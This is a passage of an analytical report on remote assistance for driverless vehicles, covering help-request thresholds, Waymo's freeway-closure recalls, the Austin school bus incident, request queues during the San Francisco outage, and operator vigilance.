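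To prevent this, they propose that an operator may assist or drive a vehicle only in conditions where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection, perhaps using a separate system dedicated to it. They call these conditions the teleoperation ODD. In one example, the ADS can drive only in dry weather, but the vehicle can still bring itself to a low-risk stop in rain. A remote operator may take over when it starts to rain, but should not continue once it starts to snow, because neither system can cope with snow.

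The proposal is based on worked examples rather than tests, and it has a drawback that the paper acknowledges. A system that can stop the vehicle safely in difficult surroundings, with nobody to fall back on, is itself a Level 4 system. Companies often want remote operators because they have not been able to automate driving in those surroundings. Still, the proposal turns a vague promise into something an engineer can check for each stretch of road.

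It also suggests a way to work out how early a vehicle must send a request. The vehicle should still be able to stop at the last good place if nobody answers. Suppose it is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second), the longest acceptable wait for an answer is 20 seconds, and gentle braking takes another 210 metres. It covers 580 metres while waiting, so it must send the request about 790 metres, or half a mile, before the last good stopping place. On-board sensors probably can't interpret a pattern of cones reliably from that far away. On fast roads, the vehicle therefore needs warning from a map or a list of closures, or it has to slow down before it is certain what is ahead.

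Companies have also prepared for minimal risk manoeuvres that leave a vehicle stopped in a bad place. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped vehicle at 2 mph from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph as a last resort, so that a badly placed car doesn't have to wait for someone to come and move it.

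### How much doubt should trigger a request

Every detector needs a setting for how much doubt it takes to trigger a request, and elementary decision theory supplies a rule for choosing one. Let *p* be the probability that the ADS will mishandle the situation if it carries on alone. Let *M* be the cost of mishandling it, and *A* the cost of asking, which includes the operator's time and any delay to passengers and traffic. Carrying on alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. If help reliably solves the problem, asking costs *A*. The vehicle should therefore ask when

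*p* × *M* > *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / *M*.

In words, it should ask when the probability of mishandling the situation exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of mishandling.

Some invented prices show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose a request costs $2. If the worst likely outcome is blocking a side street for a few minutes, at a cost of $100, the vehicle should ask once *p* passes 2%. If one in 1,000 entries into a closed freeway lane leads to a collision that costs $10 million, and the rest are harmless, the average entry costs $10,000 and the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The same detector should therefore be far more sensitive on a freeway than on a side street.

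The formula holds only if operators solve every problem. If they solve only a fraction *h*, because some answers are wrong or arrive too late, the threshold becomes *A* / (*h* × *M*), so it doubles when *h* is one half. Requests and stops also need separate thresholds. Slight doubt justifies a request from a moving vehicle because the request does little harm, but a stop in a live traffic lane can do serious harm and needs stronger grounds.

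The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that the software mishandles about 2% of the situations to which it assigns a *p* of 2%. Engineers can check this for common situations, but they seldom have enough data to confirm a figure like one in 5,000 for a rare one. For the most dangerous situations, a rule that ignores *p* may be better, such as requesting help at any sign of roadworks on a freeway.

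Even a good detector will produce mostly unneeded requests if real trouble is rare. In a hypothetical fleet, vehicles leave their ODD 100 times in a million miles. The detector catches 95% of these exits and raises one false alarm every 500 miles. Over the million miles, it makes 95 useful requests and 2,000 unneeded ones and misses 5 exits, so fewer than one request in 20 is useful.

An engineer could make the detector more sensitive. Suppose the new setting catches 99% of exits but raises a false alarm every 100 miles:

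| Per million miles | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True ODD exits | 100 | 100 |
| Useful requests | 95 | 99 |
| Unneeded requests | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed requests | 5 | 1 |
| Useful share of all requests | 4.5% | 1.0% |

The change adds 8,004 requests and catches four more exits, or about 2,000 requests for each extra exit caught. At $2 a request, each extra catch costs about $4,000. The new setting is therefore worth using if a missed exit costs $10,000 but not if it costs $100, as the threshold rule implies. A company that looked only at the share of requests that were useful would reject the setting in both cases.

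A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would send 8,380 requests a week at the original setting and miss 20 exits. If each request took two minutes, they would take about 280 hours in total, a small part of the 11,760 agent-hours that Waymo's staffing provides. Waymo's real request rate may be very different, but on these invented numbers, a shortage of staff would be a weak reason to use an insensitive detector.

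The example also treats misses as independent. But vehicles in a fleet run the same software and drive the same roads, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next probably will too, and a week's 20 misses could all happen at one set of roadworks.

### What vehicles request help with

Companies have published little about the content of requests. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path round an obstacle, so a raw count combines housekeeping requests with driving ones. Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example of what prompts a request from an Aurora truck. Motional's example is a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, where an agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage.

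In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved help getting around unusual static obstacles. The company told Senator Markey that this share had fallen to about 6% by March 2026, and credited the drop to better lane changing and other avoidance skills. It aims to reduce the need for help further by using the paths its agents have reviewed as training data.

Motional gave only shares, not totals, so the fall could mean different things. Suppose it handled 100 requests over a given distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at ten, obstacle requests fell to fewer than one over the same distance, leaving agents with about 11 requests in total. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle requests fell to six but other requests rose to 94, and agents were as busy as before. Motional's explanation makes a real improvement likely, but the figures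 alone do not show how large it was or whether the vehicles need less help overall.

Intervention requests can become less frequent because the software drives better, or because it has become more confident without becoming more accurate. A static obstacle easily triggers a request because the planner runs out of paths and the vehicle stops. As engineers solve such cases, more of the remaining difficulty may lie in situations where the vehicle has a clear path but should not take it.

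### When the ADS detects nothing wrong

The main weakness of any arrangement that depends on the vehicle to request help is that it may fail to do so. Brettin and colleagues list three things that can happen at the edge of an ODD: a planned handover, a detected exit that leads to a stop, and an undetected exit, which produces no request. An ADS that leaves its ODD without detecting it may drive well for a time, but if something then fails, only luck determines whether the vehicle can stop safely. The threshold rule does not protect against this, because software that has confidently misclassified the scene will calculate a *p* close to zero.

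An ADS can also detect a hazard but fail to respond adequately. In May 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Manufacturers must file such a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, for every recall.

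Waymo's incidents at freeway closures are the best-documented recent case of vehicles driving on when they should not have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version dated 2 July, gives the company's own chronology. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles entered active construction lanes on 18 May by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

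The report gives two causes, which may have acted together. The ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, or it "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause suggests a planner that weighed the closure against other dangers when it should have treated the closure as forbidden ground. In either case the car had what looked like an acceptable path. Waymo has not said which detectors were running, but it is easy to see how all five techniques could fail at a closed lane:

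| Detector | What it checks | Why it might stay quiet at a closed freeway lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD rules | Whether the road and conditions are within limits | The map still shows an open lane |
| Self-diagnosis | Whether sensors and computers work | They all work |
| Uncertainty and novelty | Whether the scene is hard to classify or unfamiliar | Cones and signs are familiar objects |
| Planner | Whether any permitted path exists | A car fits between the cones |
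| Stuck timer | Whether the vehicle is making progress | The car is moving at speed |

The recall report does not record whether any of the 13 cars requested help. The Phoenix cars probably did not request help with the closure before they entered it, since by Waymo's account they did not recognise the signs. They could still have requested help for another reason, or after they entered. The Bay Area cars are harder to judge, because a car that recognised the closure but gave it too little weight might also have requested help. One passenger there told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it neared the point where the lanes merged. That suggests the software was struggling, but a passenger cannot see whether a car has contacted anyone. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, so it presumably knows whether any of the cars requested help.

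Remote assistance appears in the report only as part of the remedy. Waymo made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a vehicle has entered a freeway construction zone, which implies that agents could previously do less for a car there than Waymo now wants. These changes would help a car get out of a zone. To prevent cars from entering, Waymo relied on better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, lower speed when the vehicle detects that it may be in one, and better advance identification of planned closures. By 29 June it had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation.

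The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold traffic back. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the department had found an imminent hazard in the "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present. The incursions had continued after the restrictions and corrective action that followed the May incidents.

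Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo noted the incidents near the Route 101 site had involved no injuries or collisions. Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that one was for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that 11 such entries led to the freeway recall and that Waymo's filing offered no final fix.

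Groveman's reasons cover where the cars drove but not whether they requested help. If the cars sent no request, Waymo has to improve detection, and adding agents would not help. If they sent one and drove in anyway, the fault lies in what a vehicle does while it waits, and the remedy might be for it to slow down or leave the freeway until someone replies. The July report is not enough to determine which happened in November, because Waymo changed both the software and the remote assistance arrangements in between.

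The most promising fix for planned roadworks is to load the closures into the vehicle's map. Waymo described the Phoenix closures as planned in advance, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. With closures mapped, a vehicle can check whether its route crosses one instead of having to recognise it from cones, and can reroute or request help miles ahead. A control centre that notices one incident could also warn other cars, which might have helped in the Bay Area, where seven cars entered closed lanes on one day.

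A traffic break allows no such preparation, because officers create it on the spot. The lanes ahead are open and the map is correct, so the planner may classify a gap beside the patrol car as a normal chance to overtake. Now that engineers have seen this case, they can add a rule that the vehicle should stay behind emergency lights moving across several lanes and request help. But the vehicle may not request help when it meets an improvised signal that engineers haven't yet seen, and then only a person who sees what is happening can start the intervention.

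## Answering the vehicle's request: wording, waiting and overload

A vehicle that sends a request still needs a correct answer in time to use it. Whether it gets one depends on how the request describes the problem, how long the operator takes to respond, and how many other vehicles are waiting.

### What a request contains

A request for remote assistance usually combines a view of the scene with a task for the operator. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine people with at least a year's experience of remote operation to rate 57 pieces of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). The four who considered remote assistance all gave live camera video a 2, from the handover to the operator until the vehicle drives on alone. On average, they gave the software's confidence score 0.75 and an explanation of its reasoning 0.50.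 The sample was small, and the question was about displaying the information permanently. The low scores are still surprising, because an operator who knew that the software was 97% sure of something would have a reason to check again before overruling it.

The task can take several forms:

| Form of request | Example | What the operator can send back | Typical weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
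| Yes/no question | Is this object an empty bag? | One of two answers | The operator cannot add what the question leaves out |
| Choice among plans | Three paths round a parked lorry | One of the plans, or sometimes a different one | All the plans may be poor, and a hurried operator may take the default |
| Open call for help | The vehicle is stuck and has no plan | A hand-drawn path, a new route or a field crew | Slow, and dependent on the operator's skill |

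Yes/no questions are quick to answer and easy to train people for. Waymo told Senator Markey that it matches each request only with an agent certified for that type, so a simple question can also go to more people. But the engineers who write the question decide in advance what the operator can report. If a child is running after the empty bag, a truthful "yes" is dangerous because it leaves out the child.

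A proposed plan shows the operator what the vehicle will do next. At Motional, the agent can approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes an earlier research design in which the vehicle offers up to three paths, each labelled with the ODD limits the vehicle would have to break to follow it.

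Their software first marks the obstacle on the vehicle's map. It then opens up areas that the vehicle may not normally use: bus driveways, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and the far side of a solid line. It searches for routes through the enlarged area and gives each stretch a cost:

cost = *w*₁ × distance + *w*₂ / preference

Engineers set the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the preference for each kind of area, with bus driveways ranked ahead of pavements. A further step turns the best-scoring routes into paths that a car can follow. The operator sees these paths with the best-scoring one highlighted, picks one and takes responsibility for the legality of the exception. The vehicle remains responsible for driving and safety, and can still stop with a minimal risk manoeuvre.

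The choice of weights can change which path the software recommends. Suppose a bus driveway has a preference of 5 and a pavement 3, and the choice is between 60 metres of driveway and 40 metres of pavement. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 100, the driveway has a cost of 80 and the pavement about 73, so the software recommends the pavement. With *w*₂ = 200, the costs are 100 and about 107, so it recommends the driveway. An operator who usually accepts the highlighted path is relying on a number that an engineer chose months earlier. The labels are a partial protection, because an operator who reads "drives on pavement" knows what they are about to permit.

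Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the idea in simulation. If the search finds no path, their algorithm only reports an error, and the operator needs another way to help, such as placing points on the road for the vehicle to follow.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, sent a question to remote assistance, and drove on after receiving the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

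At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central divider. The weather was clear and the road dry. The Waymo, with nobody inside, was heading east in the left through lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

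The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the eastbound side. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

The vehicle initiated the request correctly. It detected the bus, stopped, and sent its request to a trained person over a working link before going on. The stop was lawful, and the violation resulted from the person's reply.

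The NTSB has not explained what the agent saw or why the agent answered "No", so it is too early to blame the wording. But the question has weaknesses that a designer could remove. It combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so the ADS cannot determine from a "No" which of them is false. It also does not state that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "No".

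It would be safer to ask whether the bus has switched off its red lights and folded in its stop arms. Only "yes" would release the car. It would stay where it was if the agent answered "no" or "can't tell", or didn't answer. A mistaken "no" would cause a short delay. A mistaken "yes" would still release the car, so the company could also require a second agent to agree. If each agent erred once in 200 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000. In practice they would be watching the same video and would make some of the same mistakes, but a school bus stop is brief and a second answer would add little delay.

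The vehicle's power to reject advice did not help. An empty lane beside a school bus can pass a check for collisions, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may step out too late for anyone to brake. The ADS also could not easily check a reply about the thing it was unsure of. A check on advice needs to cover traffic rules as well as collisions, and an ADS that detects a possible extended stop arm should require more than a one-word reply before it moves.

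Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 release had changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Some vehicles then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the ADS determined that they were in its way. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. It changed how the ADS weighs the risk of obstructing a bus, and would not by itself prevent a wrong reply from an agent.

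The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. It added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. NHTSA has begun to examine whether the recall worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The logs could show how many of these incidents involved an agent's reply, and the remedy depends on that number.

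### How long an answer takes

The delay before an answer includes the time for data to travel to the control centre and back, any wait for a free operator, and the time the operator needs to notice the request, understand the scene and reply. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) measured the operator's part as reaction time, from the request's appearance on the screen to its acceptance, and completion time, from acceptance to solution.

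Public debate has concentrated on how long signals take to travel between the car and the agent, partly because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels less than three metres in the extra 0.2 seconds. Waymo says the whole exchange takes a "matter of seconds". If that means ten seconds, the network accounts for only 3–5% of it. Moving every agent to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds on requests now handled abroad, but a clearer question or a shorter queue might save several seconds.

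These figures leave out the worst cases, which Senator Markey had also asked for. A median can stay at 150 milliseconds even if the link sometimes freezes. An average can also be low when a few waits are long. If 99% of answers take five seconds and 1% take five minutes, the average is about eight seconds. A vehicle that blocks a junction is likely to be among the 1%.

Waymo says the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers, which reduces the harm from slow replies. It also means that agents will often be studying a scene when the request disappears, and that the requests that last long enough to need an answer will tend to be the harder ones. As the software improved, the same agents would look slower and less accurate because fewer of the requests they answered would be easy.

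An answer can also be out of date by the time the vehicle acts on it. An agent may correctly report that a bus has no lights flashing, and the driver may switch them on a second later. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, but this protection works only if the vehicle can detect the conflict. A simple addition would be an expiry time on every answer, after which the vehicle has to ask again.

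### One operator and several requests

A company can serve more vehicles if one operator can handle several requests at once. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how well people do this. Their 23 participants, who had no experience of remote control, guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks, which they viewed from above on an ordinary monitor. One to four vehicles requested help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through.

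Each participant tried three methods. In path planning, the software offered paths and the participant picked one. With waypoints, the participant clicked points for the vehicle to connect. In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the whole path with the mouse. Each participant completed 12 conditions, which combined the three methods with four different numbers of vehicles, and handled 30 requests.

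When more vehicles asked for help at once, more requests went unfinished (the paper calls these "missed", though here the vehicles had asked) and stopped vehicles went longer without attention. Mental workload rose most between one vehicle and two, from 5.5 to 7.8 on a 20-point scale, then reached 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Drawing paths by hand suffered most when four vehicles asked together.

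| Measure | Path planning | Waypoints | Trajectory guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Fewest inputs needed per vehicle at the initial zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Path planning came out best on every main measure, including satisfaction, although the paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction for it. Much of its success came from giving operators less to do, as the bottom row of the table shows. The experiment covered only vehicles that could still work out usable paths but lacked permission or confidence to take one. It included no deliberately bad paths, so it cannot show whether operators with four vehicles waiting would notice a dangerous proposal. This matters because the vehicles that most need help may also propose the worst paths.

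Colley and colleagues also tracked where people looked and found that they paid very little attention to the list of waiting requests. A new entry there may go unseen while the operator works on another vehicle, so a control centre should probably not rely on a silent list to show that a request has become urgent.

Schrank and colleagues got a more encouraging result with people closer to the intended workforce. Their 34 participants had the technical qualifications that German law requires of a remote supervisor. They dealt with a blocked lane, a change of route and an unclear object (a puddle reflecting nearby buildings). In some rounds they also had to compare each item in a sequence with one that came one or two steps earlier. Even then, they understood the scenes well enough and resolved them quickly. But a memory task only imitates the mental load of a second vehicle, because participants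 can neglect it without holding up traffic or stranding anyone.

Their interviews led Wolf and Diermeyer to test what the screen should show before a request arrives. They built two versions of a clickable display, a fixed one that showed the same information throughout and one that showed less until the vehicle asked for help. In an online test with 36 people, the average task time was 76.7 seconds with the fixed version and 64.8 with the other. The usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6, but wrong clicks also rose, from 10 to 14. Everyone used the fixed version first and then repeated the same scenario with the other, so practice alone could explain at least part of the gain in speed. Hiding information until it is needed is a plausible idea, but a fair test would have half the participants start with each version.

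### When nobody answers

Every service needs a rule for requests that get no reply. Aurora's trucks should pull over or make another safe manoeuvre, and Interiano wrote that this safety requirement applies if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason". That wording sensibly covers a busy specialist, an incapacitated one and a broken link, because the truck cannot distinguish between them. Aurora does not state how long a truck waits for a reply. The limit needs to be long enough to avoid needless stops but short enough that the truck is not left waiting in traffic.

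If Motional's staff cannot solve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone out. Waymo's vehicles can drive on to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. If one of Waymo's centres fails, another takes over.

All these rules suit a single vehicle with its own problem, such as a truck stopped on a hard shoulder. But when hundreds of cars stop in the same district, they can block the roads for everyone, including the field crews sent to move them.

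### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut electricity to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they may occasionally ask an agent to confirm before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a "concentrated spike" of confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some vehicles waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

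The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 Waymo stoppages in its coverage of a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026. Many of the vehicles stood at junctions or blocked emergency services. People trying to reach the company also had to wait. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency director testified that dispatchers had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

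A simple model shows how a service that normally answers in seconds can end up like this. Suppose 70 agents, the number Waymo later reported for its whole operation, serve only the affected city and take 30 seconds per answer. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. Suppose also that each car drives for two minutes between dark signals, asks for confirmation at every one and waits there for a reply.

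With few cars, nobody waits, and each car repeats a cycle of 2.5 minutes: two of driving and half a minute for the answer. The agents can keep up with 140 × 2.5 = 350 cars. Beyond that number, a queue forms and the cycle lengthens until the cars ask no faster than the agents can answer. With *N* cars, the cycle then lasts *N* / 140 minutes, and the wait before an agent picks up the request is

wait = *N* / 140 − 2.5 minutes.

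| Cars in the affected area | Wait before an agent responds | Cars moving | Cars stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | None | 160 | 40 |
| 350 | None | 280 | 70 |
| 500 | 1.1 minutes | 280 | 220 |
| 700 | 2.5 minutes | 280 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 minutes | 280 | 720 |

The third column matters most. The agents release 140 cars a minute and each drives for two minutes, so no more than 280 can be moving at once. Every car beyond the first 350 only adds to the number standing at junctions. Even with fewer than 350 cars, some would wait when requests happened to bunch together, and traffic jams would lengthen the waits because agents take longer to judge a crowded scene. If the average answer took 45 seconds, only about 187 cars could be moving at once.

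The model deliberately assumes that cars ask for help often. If they asked at only one dark signal in ten, they would drive for 20 minutes between requests, and 70 agents could serve 2,870 cars without a queue. Waymo did have a backlog, so the cars probably asked more often than that, the answers took longer, or far fewer than 70 agents were free to answer. The Office of Senator Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

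For 1,000 cars, doubling the number of agents, halving the time per answer or having the cars ask half as often would each double the number of moving cars to 560. Extra agents take the longest to arrange in an emergency. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It said that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, and that it was giving its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is reasonable, because a request that causes little delay on a quiet day delays hundreds of other vehicles during an outage. The amount of doubt needed to justify a request should therefore rise with the length of the queue. However, the ADS might then also drop the requests it most needs, such as at a dark junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

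Removing cars works even faster. In the model, taking 650 of the 1,000 cars off the road would eliminate the queue without reducing the number in motion. Koopman made a practical version of this argument to Fortune (2025), calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its vehicles to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Zoox has a rule that could take effect earlier. It monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, when necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, adds staff or moves sessions to another centre.

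A queue that treats every request separately also works poorly when cars block one another. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent may give the car at the back a correct answer that it cannot use until the car in front moves. The control centre then needs someone who can see all the cars on a map and decide which to release first, putting a car that is blocking a fire engine ahead of one that has waited longer. That person could also answer a thousand identical questions at once by telling every car that the signals in a district are out. A mistake in that message would reach all of those cars, so it should be checked more carefully than a reply to a single car.

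## Letting the remote operator step in unasked

A remote operator who can see a whole fleet on a map sometimes learns of a problem before any vehicle requests help. Acting on that knowledge is called proactive intervention. It is one of the few safeguards against a vehicle failing to request help, because it doesn't rely on the vehicle detecting its own trouble. But the operator has to notice the problem and choose an action that is safe to take even if they know little about the scene.

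### What an operator can know before the vehicle does

A remote operator can notice some problems on a screen. Shi and colleagues give the example of a remote assistant who deactivates a vehicle because it has a defect. In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, when the fleet manager reports odd behaviour, the remote operator first watches while the ADS keeps driving, and can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre if necessary. Watching first is sensible because odd behaviour often has a harmless explanation. A car that circles the same block twice may have a routing fault, or it may not yet have found a place to drop off a passenger.

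The fleet manager also learns of problems from traffic and radio reports, which can warn of a closure or a flood miles beyond the range of a vehicle's sensors. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA. The Washington Times reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but nobody was hurt. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

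Waymo has since used a broader version of this power twice. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that on 18 November, several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams before the company paused service. The second pause was based on a forecast. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company stopped its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of expected storms and exceptionally high tides. A regional forecast does not show which streets will flood, so Waymo stopped every trip in the region to avoid the few that might have ended in water. This was easier to justify because city officials were asking everyone to avoid nonessential travel that week.

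A pattern across the fleet is the hardest trigger to detect from inside a single vehicle. One car entering a closed lane may be a fluke, but several doing so suggest a fault in their shared software. According to NHTSA's chronology of the Phoenix freeway incidents of April 2026, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review nine days after the first car entered a work zone and one day after five more had. In May, the committee met the day after the Bay Area incidents.

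A committee that meets the next day can protect later trips, but it meets too late to keep more cars from having the same problem that day. The control centre therefore needs a standing rule that the person on duty can apply without waiting for a meeting, such as closing a stretch of freeway to the fleet once two vehicles have entered roadworks there.

### Watching, scanning and waiting for an alert

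Shi and colleagues point out that people monitor effectively only when they know what they must detect and react to. "Monitoring" can mean watching one vehicle continuously, scanning several in turn, or doing other work until software in the control centre raises an alert.

Watching a vehicle continuously gives the remote operator the best view of it but takes one operator per vehicle, which removes much of the saving from having no driver. It makes most sense for short periods, such as after a suspected fault.

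Scanning is cheaper but leaves gaps. Suppose an operator looks at ten vehicles for three seconds each. A full round takes 30 seconds, and each vehicle goes unseen for 27 of them. A problem that arises at a random moment has a 90% chance of starting while the operator is looking elsewhere, and it then waits 13.5 seconds on average. Across all cases, the average wait is 0.9 × 13.5, or about 12 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 160 metres. For *n* vehicles and *s* seconds per look, the formula is

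average wait = (*n* − 1)² × *s* / 2*n*.

| Vehicles scanned, three seconds each | Longest wait | Average wait | Average distance at 30 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 27 metres |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 5 seconds | 64 metres |
| 10 | 27 seconds | 12 seconds | 163 metres |
| 30 | 87 seconds | 42 seconds | 564 metres |

The operator can miss short events entirely. If a car misreads a red light and crosses the junction in four seconds, an operator scanning ten vehicles has a 23% chance of seeing any part of it (7 seconds out of 30), and by then it is too late to act. Scanning therefore suits problems that persist, such as a car stuck behind a parked lorry.

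The example also assumes, optimistically, that the operator recognises every problem at a glance and never stops to deal with one. In practice, an operator who helps one vehicle leaves the other nine unwatched. Colley and colleagues cite Hashimoto and others, who asked how many extra operators a fleet needs when one vehicle requires a takeover, and who wanted researchers to account for the burden of switching between vehicles. If a colleague is free, the operator can hand over the troubled vehicle and keep monitoring the others.

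Software can check every vehicle every second and does not tire. A program in the control centre could compare each route with a list of road closures, or flag a car travelling at 55 mph where the rest of the fleet has slowed to 20. Companies that do not ask staff to watch their vehicles, such as Waymo, could still use these alerts.

The main advantage of an off-vehicle alert is that it can draw on separate evidence. When a vehicle misreads a scene and its onboard detectors raise no alarm, a closure list or the movements of other cars can still reveal the problem. But the program cannot detect a closure that nobody has reported, and it cannot monitor a vehicle whose data link has failed. It also needs an alarm threshold, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as an onboard detector.

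### How well people watch

People quickly get worse at watching for rare events. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, traces this finding to research on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. It reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and that performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare.

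Both conditions hold for an operator watching a competent driverless car. In the hypothetical fleet used earlier to compare detector settings, vehicles failed to request help five times in a million miles. An operator watching five cars that average 20 mph oversees 100 miles of driving an hour, and would encounter one missed request every 2,000 hours, or about one per working year. As the ADS improves, missed requests become rarer and the operator is less likely to be ready for the next one.

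A break schedule that works for operators who answer requests may not suit those who have to watch for problems. May Mobility's reply to Senator Markey describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. If an operator were watching, most of the decline in attention would already have happened an hour before the break began. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, which would be a long time to spend watching for something that almost never happens.

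Technology may catch the worst lapses in attention. SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety research centre, concluded from a series of workshops that systems which detect tired or distracted drivers can be adapted for remote operators. A camera that can detect closed eyes is less likely to detect that an operator is looking at the right screen without taking it in.

Even an alert operator needs time to develop situation awareness, an understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness* that this awareness is likely to be poorer and slower to develop in remote operators, because they have seen little of what led up to the situation and rely on second-hand information. An operator who steps in unasked may be worse off than one who answers a request, because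 nothing from the vehicle directs their attention.

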